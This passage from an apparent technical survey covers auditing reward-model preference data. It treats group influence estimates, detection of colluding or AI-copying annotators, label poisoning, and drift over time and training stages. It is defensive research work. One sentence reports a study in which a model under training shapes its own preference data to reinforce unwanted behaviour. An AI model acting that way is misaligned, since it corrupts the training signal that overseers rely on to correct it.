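The largest change helps against masking because a bad example should stand out in at least one subset with few similar ones. A sound example should look normal in at least one subset, so the smallest change helps against swamping. In simulations with strong swamping, a method that deleted one example at a time flagged nearly all the sound examples, while the random-group method kept its false positive rate below the intended 5%.

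Later tests of the method were less favourable. Barry, Bhagwat and colleagues (2021) report in *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile* that it often misses influential examples, and they cite another study in which it failed to overcome swamping. Their own version measures the relationship between variables in a way that handles skewed data better, and it outperformed the original in their simulations.

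The method assumes that bad examples make up less than half the data. If 12 of the 20 annotators coordinate, the subset that looks clean may consist entirely of their labels.

It also becomes harder to use as the dataset grows. To test one of the eight coordinated labels, the auditor might draw nine of the other 19 at random, and about one draw in 420 would contain none of the remaining seven. But in a dataset of 15,000 pairs with 600 bad labels, a random half will almost always contain between 260 and 340 of them, so the auditor has practically no chance of drawing a half that is nearly free of bad labels.

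Leaving out whole annotators may work better. If eight of 500 annotators are colluding, a random half of the annotators excludes all eight about once in 270 draws. The auditor would still have to fit a model to each draw, and nobody appears to have tried this with a reward model.

### Clustering labels before scoring them

The auditor can also cluster labels by their gradients and estimate the effect of removing each cluster. In the 20-label example, the gradient of the loss is the prediction minus the label, which is −0.6 for every 1 and 0.4 for every 0. Clustering therefore separates the 1s from the 0s perfectly, and would do so even if the coordinated annotators were in the majority. It does not show which cluster is wrong, so the auditor still needs a trusted set.

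Patel and colleagues consider a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example. If a region contains many duplicates, removing one doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero even though the classifier needs at least one of them. Scoring the duplicates as a cluster recovers their value. They therefore recommend scoring clusters of near-duplicates, or whole sources of data.

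Clusters can also reveal conflicts within a group. An annotator's scores may add up to zero because none of their labels matter, or because the harmful and helpful ones cancel out. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, split random groups of training images of handwritten digits into two clusters by gradient. In one group, the clusters had opposite effects on the model's loss for several digits.

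They then improved the estimate for the whole group by giving each cluster's contribution its own weight, chosen to allow for the group's effect on the curvature. On photographs of dogs and fish, with 30% of the training data removed, the R² of the predicted changes (1 would be perfect) rose from 0.891, with a single weight for the whole group, to 0.945. For a larger image classifier, with 1% removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. Clustering gradients by ordinary distance worked about as well as a more elaborate method and took 0.3 seconds instead of 59.

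These tests are only indirect evidence for an audit. Choi and colleagues used random groups, did not search for colluding labels, and took the proximal Bregman response as their benchmark instead of retraining from scratch. In a reward model, the auditor should also scale the gradients to equal length before clustering, because memorised labels have very small gradients.

Most clusters in a good dataset will be honest labels that agree because the answer is clear. A cluster is worth investigating if removing it would reduce the fault. The auditor can then check whether a few annotators supplied most of its labels.

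### Neural networks and language models

The exact results above are for linear regression, but group effects differ from summed scores in neural networks too. In their work on interactions between examples, Heo and colleagues compared summed influence scores with the results of retraining, using groups deliberately built from similar examples. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to the image classifier ResNet-9. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was high in the easiest cases but close to zero in the hardest. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as summed influence.

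Adding a term for each pair of examples in a group raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. The term is positive when two examples push the model in similar directions. It comes from the curvature of the behaviour measure, so it does not change the estimate when the measure is linear in the parameters. The prediction in the 20-label example is linear in this way, so the estimate for the eight coordinated labels would stay at 0.24.

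Depending on the measure, summed scores can overestimate the effect of removing labels instead of underestimating it. Suppose the auditor measures the loss on a trusted label of 0, which is half the square of the prediction. Removing the eight coordinated labels lowers this loss by 0.080, but the summed scores predict a fall of 0.096. Adding the pairwise term gives 0.067, which is too low but slightly closer. An auditor therefore cannot treat a summed score as a lower limit on the true effect.

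Summed scores often work well for random groups. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) removed random groups of up to 200 examples from the training data of neural networks that classify items in a graph. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss fell only slightly as the groups grew. This is consistent with the results of Heo and colleagues, because random groups contain few near-copies. Coordinated labels are more like the groups of similar examples, where summed scores did worst.

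The number of parameters also matters because, in ordinary linear regression, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) notes that influence functions often underestimate the effects of removing examples, especially in models with many parameters. Heo and colleagues tested a correction that carries the linear formula one step further, but its results were unstable.

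The evidence for large language models comes from selecting training data rather than removing it. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 training examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3 over seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Accounting for overlap between examples raised the average to 66.9. Overlap therefore matters at this scale, although these examples were neither mislabelled nor coordinated.

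For a reward model, the underestimate can be much worse than in the linear example. If the 20 annotators all compare the same two answers and eight prefer the flattering one, the best-fitting probability for that answer is again 0.40, which puts its score 0.41 below the other answer's. The summed influence scores predict that removing the eight labels would widen this gap by 1.0. But the remaining 12 labels all favour the other answer, so the gap would grow without limit unless training penalised extreme scores. Nobody appears to have measured how far a real reward model moves when an auditor removes a whole group of coordinated preference labels. Until then, the linear formulas are better for choosing which groups to test by retraining than for predicting the result.

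## Finding coordinated annotators from their pattern of agreement

The auditor has to identify the annotators in a group before estimating the effect of removing them. Annotators who coordinate agree with one another more often than their individual accuracy can explain, and this excess agreement is easiest to see on the examples they mislabel.

Suppose two annotators answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions, and an expert finds that each got 80% of them right. If they work independently, both will be wrong on about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, or 8. If one copies every answer from the other, both will be wrong on 40.

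### Why shared errors say more than overall agreement

Copying every answer also raises the pair's overall agreement from 68% to 100%. But honest annotators agree more as they become more accurate, so a high agreement rate could come from either copying or accuracy. If one annotator copies a quarter of the other's answers, the pair will agree on 76% of the questions, as will two independent annotators who are each right 86% of the time. The pairs differ in how often both annotators are wrong together, which is on about 16 questions for the copying pair and about 4 for the accurate pair.

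*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models in this way. It looks only at questions that both models get wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most of the others by being right. When a question has more than two possible answers, the auditor can also check whether both annotators gave the same wrong answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two annotators with error rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

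share of items both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two annotators each have an error rate of 0.2, the probability that both are wrong on the same question is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Sixteen shared errors in 200 questions is a rate of 0.08, so ρ = 0.25, which equals the share of answers copied.

Sixteen shared errors would be weak evidence in a large workforce. An honest pair has only a 0.7% chance of reaching that number, but 500 annotators form 124,750 pairs, so about 870 honest pairs would reach it if everyone answered the same questions. The auditor would need a threshold of 23 shared errors to expect less than one false alarm. A pair that copied half its answers would reach this threshold about 60% of the time.

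Hard questions also produce shared errors. If annotators are right on 95% of the easy half of the questions and 65% of the hard half, their overall accuracy is still 80%, but two independent annotators will be wrong together on about 12 or 13 questions instead of 8. The auditor should therefore compare annotators on questions of similar difficulty.

### Clustering annotators without checked answers

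Auditors rarely know the correct answers to hundreds of questions that the same annotators labelled. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method that uses only the annotators' labels.

It relies on a regularity in how often honest annotators agree. If two annotators have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on a share

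½ + 2(a₁ − ½)(a₂ − ½)

of the questions. Three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%. One number per annotator determines every rate, so 100 numbers are enough to predict all 4,950 rates among 100 annotators. Colluders break this pattern. Two people may each agree with everyone else as often as an annotator with an accuracy of 0.8 would, which implies that they should agree with each other 68% of the time. If they agree 95% of the time, something besides the truth is connecting their answers.

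Traganitis and Giannakis use the Dawid–Skene model, in which each annotator has a confusion matrix with K² entries for K possible labels. The agreement rate of two honest annotators is a dot product of two lists of K² numbers. Apart from its diagonal, the table of agreement rates among honest annotators therefore has rank at most K², so every column is a weighted sum of the same K² basic columns. A preference pair has two possible labels, so four basic columns are enough.

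The method has five steps:

1. For every pair of annotators, calculate the share of their common items on which they gave the same label. Leave a gap if they have no items in common.
2. Split the resulting matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, which contains a few large exceptions. The sparse part absorbs the diagonal, where each annotator agrees perfectly with themselves, and isolated coincidences. This step also fills the gaps.
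3. Express each annotator's column in the low-rank part as a mixture of a few other annotators' columns. Honest annotators' columns should combine to reproduce one another. Use these links to divide the annotators into two clusters.
4. Decide which cluster is honest.
5. Combine the suspects' labels into a single set, and count it as one annotator when estimating the right answers.

The last step keeps any useful information in the suspects' labels while reducing the whole group to one vote.

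Step 4 needs information from outside the labels. The auditor can assume that most annotators are honest and choose the larger cluster, or can choose the cluster that contains someone known to be honest. If 30 of 50 annotators are colluding, an auditor using the first rule will blame the 20 honest ones. The second rule can work even when colluders are the majority, but only if the trusted person is in fact honest. One of the outsiders who labelled the trusted set could be that person, provided they had labelled enough of the same items as the annotators under investigation.

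The method also assumes that there are more than K² honest annotators, that they do better than chance, and that their errors are independent given the true label. That means at least five honest annotators for preference pairs and ten for three classes. With 60 annotators, three classes and a trusted annotator, the method could in principle cope with 50 colluders. The colluders may label in any way, as long as they choose their labels without seeing the honest ones.

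### How well the clustering works

Traganitis and Giannakis first simulated 60 annotators and 5,000 items in three classes. Each annotator labelled a random fifth of the items, so a typical pair had about 200 in common. The colluders all gave the same wrong label to each item in a chosen share, which the researchers call corrupted. On the remaining items, one type of colluder always answered correctly, and the other made independent mistakes like an ordinary annotator.

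The researchers compared their method with majority voting, Dawid–Skene and robust matrix completion. Robust matrix completion fits one accuracy per annotator to the agreement rates and then weights the votes, without identifying colluders.

| Method | Colluders who are otherwise always right | Colluders who otherwise make ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Accuracy fell gradually as colluders joined | Accuracy fell as they corrupted more items |
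| Dawid–Skene | Accuracy fell quickly to 50% | Coped with up to 20% colluders, then did worst |
| Robust matrix completion | Accuracy fell gradually as colluders joined | Accuracy stayed fairly stable as they corrupted more items |
| Agreement clustering | High accuracy and almost perfect detection | High accuracy, but found nobody when they corrupted few items |

Dawid–Skene probably did badly because it treated the colluders' agreement as evidence that their labels were correct. In the test where its accuracy fell to 50%, the colluders had corrupted half the items.

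The researchers then added simulated colluders to six real datasets with 39 to 269 annotators each. When the colluders corrupted 90% of the items and labelled the rest correctly, majority voting and Dawid–Skene tolerated very few of them. Robust matrix completion did better until about half the annotators were colluding. Clustering with one trusted annotator was the most accurate method overall. When the colluders corrupted half the items and made ordinary mistakes on the rest, clustering was still the most accurate in most cases, but its results varied more.

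These results are encouraging for detecting large groups of careless colluders. A colluder who answers 90% of questions wrong would probably fail an ordinary quality check anyway. On some of the real datasets, accuracy dipped when only 10% of annotators were colluding. Traganitis and Giannakis suggest that their clustering step may work badly when groups differ greatly in size, as they would if eight of 500 annotators (1.6%) were colluding.

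### Colluders who misbehave only occasionally

The method fails most seriously when colluders corrupt few items and otherwise behave normally. When 30% of the annotators colluded this way, it put everyone in one cluster and so detected no colluders.

Annotators who collude on only a few prompts can be hard to detect from their overall agreement rate. Suppose two colluders label with 80% accuracy, like ordinary annotators, except that they always choose the flattering answer on the 4% of prompts where a user states a mistaken belief. Their overall agreement rises from 68% to 69.3%. Over 200 items that both label, that is fewer than three extra agreements, while the number of agreements between two honest annotators typically varies by six or seven. The colluders would need about 12,000 items in common to stand out by three standard errors.

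The auditor can do much better by building the agreement matrix only from prompts where the fault could appear. Of the 200 common items, about eight would contain a mistaken belief. The colluders would be wrong together on all eight, while two independent annotators with 80% accuracy would be wrong together on an average of 0.3. Real annotators may find these prompts harder than others, so the baseline should come from honest annotators' results on the same prompts. The auditor must also select items by prompt, not by label. Any two labels that favour flattery on the same item agree by definition, so selecting such labels would make everyone look coordinated.

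Annotators in preference datasets also tend to label too few of the same pairs for this. If 500 annotators each label 67 pairs drawn at random from 15,000, two annotators will have only 0.3 pairs in common on average, and most of the matrix will be empty. Giving every annotator the same 50 pairs, as suggested earlier for comparing individual annotators, would also help here, especially if half of those pairs contained a mistaken belief.

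Simpler filters can miss coordinated annotators because they score each person separately. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight people label each post and removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. This is a sensible way to catch people who don't read the posts, but if the same five of the eight coordinated, they would form the majority and pass.

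Another option is to reduce the damage from colluders without finding them. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* proposes dividing each vote's weight by the estimated probability that the annotator would label that item, so each vote from a prolific annotator counts for less. The method was robust to colluders that the researchers added to real datasets. But in a separate simulation, the weighting made the combined labels less accurate when the busiest annotators were also the best.

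### Agreement without collusion

All methods that look for unusual agreement will also find annotators who share errors for innocent reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of people with similar training, who may respond similarly to the same task. People who follow the same faulty guideline will also share errors, and the more closely they follow it, the more coordinated they will look.

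Copying to save time is less innocent, though annotators who do it may not care what the model learns. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) reports that copying is common, particularly when tasks resemble a questionnaire. Its method estimates each worker's accuracy and dependence on others together, so that copied answers don't count as independent evidence. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, describes earlier work that looked for non-adversarial collusion among raters whose ratings depended strongly on one another and differed from the average.

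People can sabotage a dataset in the same way without coordinating. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer. Two contractors who did this independently would share many errors, and an auditor could easily mistake them for a team.

An auditor who only wants better labels, and not to assign blame, does not need to know why annotators agree. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a version of Dawid–Skene that first sorts annotators into groups with correlated answers. It then estimates each group's collective opinion and combines these opinions as if each group were a single annotator. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this improved both majority voting and Dawid–Skene. However, if the model estimates the groups' reliability wrongly, a large,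 careful group may lose most of its influence to a small, careless one.

An auditor who does want to know the cause can look at where the shared errors fall.

| Explanation | Where shared errors fall | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult items | Items that most annotators get wrong | The excess disappears among items of similar difficulty |
| Shared guideline or training | One topic or rule | Annotators had the same instructions and can explain the rule |
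| Copying for speed | All topics | Fast work, and matching right answers as well as wrong ones |
| Same AI model | Items that the model gets wrong | Labels match the model's own answers |
| Deliberate coordination | Items that serve the group's purpose | Ordinary agreement elsewhere, and links between accounts |

The labels alone may not show whether the annotators coordinated, so the auditor also needs to read the guideline and talk to the annotators before deciding.

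### Annotators who use AI

When annotators make matching errors, a likely explanation now is that they used the same AI model. Cox reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, but they can check only speed when a label is just a click on the preferred answer.

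In a survey that ended in March 2026, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had noticed AI use (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*). Of those 44, 28 had noticed unusually fast work and 14 had noticed very similar answers from different workers. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. The rate for preference labels may differ. But if 34% of 500 annotators consulted the same assistant, those 170 people would form more than 14,000 pairs that shared its errors, and a search for collusion would probably find them first.

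Annotators who use different AI models may still make matching errors. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. More accurate models could therefore make annotators' remaining errors look more coordinated.

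In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2).

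Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap across four datasets. This is strong evidence that a company cannot restore independence just by using a better method to combine AI labels.

Choosing models from different families may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families.

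They also devised a way to detect some shared errors without checked answers. It presents two models with a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Only one can be true, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. For preference data, an auditor could show annotators the same two answers in both orders and look for those who choose whichever comes first. The check misses consistent errors, so annotators who always choose the flattering answer would pass.

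Finding shared errors does not reveal what caused them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge. The data could not distinguish between the possible causes, which included overly literal reading, unstated conventions and similar training.

Auditors can at least test whether annotators are copying an AI model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose asking a popular model the same questions and grouping the items by its answer. Within each group, the auditor compares how often two annotators agree on the same item with how often one's label on an item matches the other's label on a different item. The score is

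agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

This example uses only the pairs for which the AI prefers the first answer, and assumes that the first answer is better in 70% of them. Two honest annotators with 80% accuracy agree on the same item 68% of the time and on different items 53% of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.15. If both copy the AI, they always choose the first answer, so both rates are 100% and the score is zero. If one annotator does the work honestly and the other copies their answers, the score is 0.47. The method averages over randomly chosen colleagues to find people who contribute little beyond the AI's answers. Calculating the score for each pair of annotators could also help distinguish copying an AI from copying another person.

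Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five common AI models. After accounting for the AI's answers, human labels were more strongly correlated with one another than AI labels were, provided the auditor sampled the same model that the annotators used. An auditor who doesn't know which model that was should try several. Their method was the most robust of those compared at finding simulated cheats in mixed crowds. It assumes that people who cheat copy the AI or answer at random on some items regardless of their own opinion, so it can miss someone who forms an opinion first and then decides whether to replace it with the AI's.

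### Combining agreement with influence

An auditor can cluster annotators by agreement alone, which shows whose labels are linked, and then use influence to estimate each cluster's effect on the behaviour measure. Summing influence scores within each cluster is a quick way to choose which ones to examine, but masking can make the sum badly wrong, so the final estimate should treat the cluster as a whole.

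This also helps with the hardest step in Traganitis and Giannakis's method, deciding which cluster is honest. Suppose the behaviour measure is the average lead of accurate answers over flattering ones on a trusted set that outsiders labelled. If removing one cluster increases this lead and removing the other reduces it, the first cluster is more likely to be the source of the flattery, even if it contains most of the annotators. The auditor then relies on the trusted set instead of assuming that most annotators are honest.

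Removing any group of annotators changes the model a little, so the auditor needs to compare the effect of removing the cluster with that of removing similar groups. The auditor can draw 199 random groups with about as many labels as the cluster and a similar mix of prompts, then estimate the effect of removing each in the same way. If the cluster is no different from the random groups, it has a 1 in 200 chance of having the largest effect. An auditor who tests ten such clusters has about a 5% chance of finding at least one with a larger effect than all the random groups it is compared with.

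The auditor can avoid circularity by clustering annotators before looking at whose labels contribute most to flattery. If the auditor starts with the annotators who contribute most and then checks whether they agree, they probably will, because labels that contribute to flattery tend to favour the same kind of answer.

A large effect does not prove collusion, since the cluster's members may only have followed a bad guideline. Annotators who have a large effect but do not form a cluster may be acting alone, or colluding too rarely for it to show in the agreement matrix.

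The closest test appears to be in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), whose defence removes, one at a time, the workers who most influence the combined answers. It does not cluster workers by agreement, and it measures their effect on the answers rather than on a model trained on those answers. Nobody appears to have tested clustering together with estimating the effect on a model, so the error rates of the combined method are unknown. Before using it, an auditor should plant a small group of colluders in a copy of the data, retrain the model, and check that the clustering finds the group and that the estimated effect has the right sign.

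## Allowing for changes in data, rules and models over time

Comparing annotators is fair only if they worked under the same conditions. A preference dataset can take months to collect, long enough for all four kinds of dataset drift to occur. Each kind distorts a different part of the influence score, (1/n) ∇Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

| What changes | Part of the score it distorts | How the distortion shows |
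|---|---|---|
| Inputs | H⁻¹, and the match between ∇B and ∇L(z) | Everyone's scores grow or shrink with the date but mostly keep their signs |
| Labelling rules | The sign of ∇B on the items the rule affects | Everyone's older labels on one topic look harmful |
| Annotators | The average of one annotator's scores | One person's scores change, but colleagues' scores on similar items do not |
| Model that writes the answers | ∇L(z), and the comparison that the score estimates | Scores change with the model version |

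A change in inputs can make a careful annotator look unusually influential. Suppose the training data has 12,000 pairs from an early period, when prompts were trivia questions, and 3,000 from a later period, when they were requests for advice. In the simplest model, the prediction for each period is the average of its labels. Removing a wrong label moves the later average four times as far as the earlier one, because it is one of 3,000 labels rather than one of 12,000. If the trusted set contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, an annotator who worked only in the later period will seem four times as influential per label as an equally careful one who worked only in the earlier period.

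If the trusted set contains only trivia, the later annotator will seem to have no influence. Detection was weaker when Min and colleagues used trusted pairs from another dataset, which may be a milder form of this problem. The auditor should choose trusted prompts that reproduce the fault and compare annotators only with others who labelled similar prompts in the same period.

### A new guideline

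Suppose a new guideline changes the right answer on 8% of yes-or-no items. An annotator who finished before the change was wrong on 5% of items under the old rule. Judged by the new rule, this person is still wrong on 5% of the unchanged items, and is now also wrong on the 95% of changed items that they originally got right:

0.92 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.122

That makes about 61 errors in 500 labels, while an equally careful colleague who worked under the new rule would make about 25. The gap is more than seven standard errors, so almost any test would flag the annotator, even though their work has not changed.

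Scoring the labels against a trusted set from each period exposes the mistake.

| Annotator | Errors by the old rule | Errors by the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, worked before the change | 5% | 12.2% |
| Careful, worked after the change | 12.2% | 5% |
| Worked after the change but kept to the old rule | 5% | 12.2% |
| Careless, worked before the change | 12.2% | 18.2% |

A careless annotator has a high error rate under both the old and new rules. A careful annotator who finished before the rule changed and one who ignored the new rule both followed the old rule, so only the dates of their labels distinguish them.

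The same comparison works for influence scores. Trusted sets from different periods may also contain different kinds of prompt, so it is best to use the same items in both sets and have outsiders label them once under each rule. If the behaviour measure is the margin, the unchanged items contribute equally to both scores, and any difference comes from the items whose right answer changed. A label that looks harmful under both rules is probably an error, while an old label that looks harmful only under the new rule is out of date. The company may need to correct an outdated label before training another model, but it is not evidence against the annotator.

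Changes to labelling rules can be small and easy to forget. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of terms from medical papers on prion disease, lists several. For example, annotators at first left "brain" unlabelled but later marked it as an anatomical location, and they began to label "died" and "death" as complications. The team merged its two annotators' work into one final version without keeping each person's labels separately, so it did not report a comparison of the two.

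### Annotators whose work changes

An annotator's accuracy can change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual annotators of the CIFAR-10H photographs, who averaged 94.9% accuracy. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then became much less accurate. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The second annotator passed the attention checks, so such checks can miss a gradual decline.

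An average error rate hides changes in an annotator's accuracy over time. An annotator who labels 120 images perfectly and then gets half of the next 80 wrong has an overall error rate of 20%, which describes neither part of the session. An auditor who plots errors or influence scores in the order of labelling can see where the work went wrong and keep the good labels.

Faster work is weak evidence of carelessness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and they more often gave the same label several times in a row. But they spent about as long on tweets where they all agreed as on tweets where they all disagreed.

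An annotator's answer may also change because the annotator has learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after the main round of work. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Experts were more consistent (0.51) than the others (0.39). The auditor should check whether the new answer is better before treating the change as a decline in quality.

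Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that months of stressful or distressing work could shift the preferences of everyone exposed to it in the same direction, but they have not measured this effect. Such a shift could look like a guideline change or even collusion, so the auditor would need to know what else the annotators were working on at the time.

An AI annotator's judgements can change suddenly when the developer releases a new version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of the same research papers. The share of papers they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between versions, while running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring and found that severity changed every time, but in no consistent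 direction.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes three ways a new version of a judge model may differ from the old one: it may shift all its scores by a similar amount, rank the items in a different order, or stop distinguishing between them. One version of Mistral Small gave 93% of research proposals the same score, even though it still wrote specific comments on each.

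If a company derives each preference label by comparing an AI judge's scores for two answers, a uniform shift in the scores leaves every label the same. A change in their order reverses some labels, and a loss of resolution produces ties. An AI annotator's identifier should therefore include its exact version, and the auditor should treat each version as a separate annotator.

### When the model saw the label

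The order of training matters too. An ordinary influence function uses only the final model, so it gives two identical labels the same score wherever they appeared in training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead estimate the effect of leaving an example out of the particular training step that used it. If step t used example z and training ended at step T, the effect is approximately

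η ∇Bᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z)

where η is the learning rate, ∇B comes from the final model and ∇L(z) from the model at step t. Each bracket represents one later step. In a direction with curvature h, each later step multiplies the effect by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.001, 1,000 later steps leave 37% of the effect where the curvature is 1, and 99% where it is 0.01.

Later training weakens an early label's effect mainly if it includes similar examples. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which loses influence if many similar texts follow but keeps it if few do. So an annotator who labelled an unusual topic early may still strongly affect the final model.

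When Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 410 million parameters, the most influential examples came in a very short period at the start and a longer one near the end. If a company trains on labels in date order, annotators who worked in the middle may seem harmless because of when their labels were used in training. Shuffling the data removes this bias, although chance still affects the influence of individual labels.

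A training example can even help a model at one stage of training and harm it at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it worse on sparrows. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern.

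Lee and colleagues also found that influence changed sign during the training of Pythia, a family of language models. They point out that opposite effects may cancel when a method adds up influence over a whole run. The total may still be a good estimate of the final effect, but it can hide how an example affected a particular stage. An auditor with saved checkpoints can compute a separate score for each stage.

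Scores that follow the training run also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most such methods assume plain gradient steps, but engineers usually train with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to past gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the formula for AdamW and compares the results with retraining. At the lowest learning rates tested, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with one billion parameters.

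At the highest learning rate, the corrected score for the Llama model reached only 0.28. In tests on small image classifiers, accuracy was also lower for examples that the model saw earlier in training, because errors build up over the later steps. If the training data were in date order, the same score would therefore be weaker evidence against an early annotator than against a late one.

### What later training stages preserve

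Chatbots usually first learn to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then learn from preferences or rewards. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an early preference survives later training. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers with different mixtures of Democratic and Republican opinions, then trained each copy further on new mixtures.

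A second round of supervised fine-tuning largely overwrote the first. All 11 copies became politically balanced when the new data were close to balanced. Further training on preference pairs with DPO preserved much more of the first round's effect. Models trained with DPO on balanced data stayed close to where they had started, and those with extreme preferences became balanced only when a clear majority of the opinions in the new data opposed theirs. The starting preference had the strongest effect when DPO came next and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, came last.

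Other results are less regular. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviours that the Tülu 3 models learned during supervised fine-tuning. Later stages strengthened some and weakened others but generally did not remove them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), models trained on different data in an earlier stage behaved very differently after supervised fine-tuning, but roughly the same after one kind of reinforcement learning.

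The format of later training data can affect whether a model retains a fact more than the format in which it first learned the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models one fact followed by ten others. The models were 37.6 percentage points more likely to retain the first fact when the later ones were presented as varied examples instead of repeated statements. The format of the first fact made little difference.

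An auditor can start by measuring the fault at the checkpoint saved after each stage. Suppose the average lead of flattering answers is 0.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.6 after DPO and 0.7 after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase occurred during DPO, so the preference labels used there are the first place to look. Supervised fine-tuning may still have contributed, for example by teaching the model a style that DPO then rewarded.

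Influence functions can also work across training stages. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) traces a fine-tuned model's answers back to data from its first stage of training. Its method found the sources of facts better than an ordinary influence function did. Tracing facts is easier than tracing flattery, which may have thousands of weak sources.

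### When labels change the data that follow

Collecting preferences in rounds creates a feedback loop. The first labels change the model, the updated model generates the next answers, and annotators can choose only between the answers they see. If early labels favour flattery, later pairs may contain two flattering answers, leaving annotators fewer chances to correct the fault.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that a model under training can shape its own preference data in ways that strengthen unwanted behaviour. A fault in the labels may therefore come from the model that wrote the answers being labelled rather than from the annotators.

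When a model influences which data is collected next, removing an early label has no single clear meaning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two comparisons. Replay changes the weight of one example and then trains on the rest of the recorded data. Renewed collection makes the same change but lets the altered model gather new data from that point on. Influence functions, TracIn, MAGIC and ordinary retraining on the recorded labels all use replay.

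The two comparisons can give opposite results. Rege proves this with a bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between options and receives rewards. Option A always gives a reward, and option B almost always does. The learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing A. It happens to choose A, and the reward raises that chance to 50%. It then makes one more choice. The behaviour measure is the learner's final probability of choosing A.

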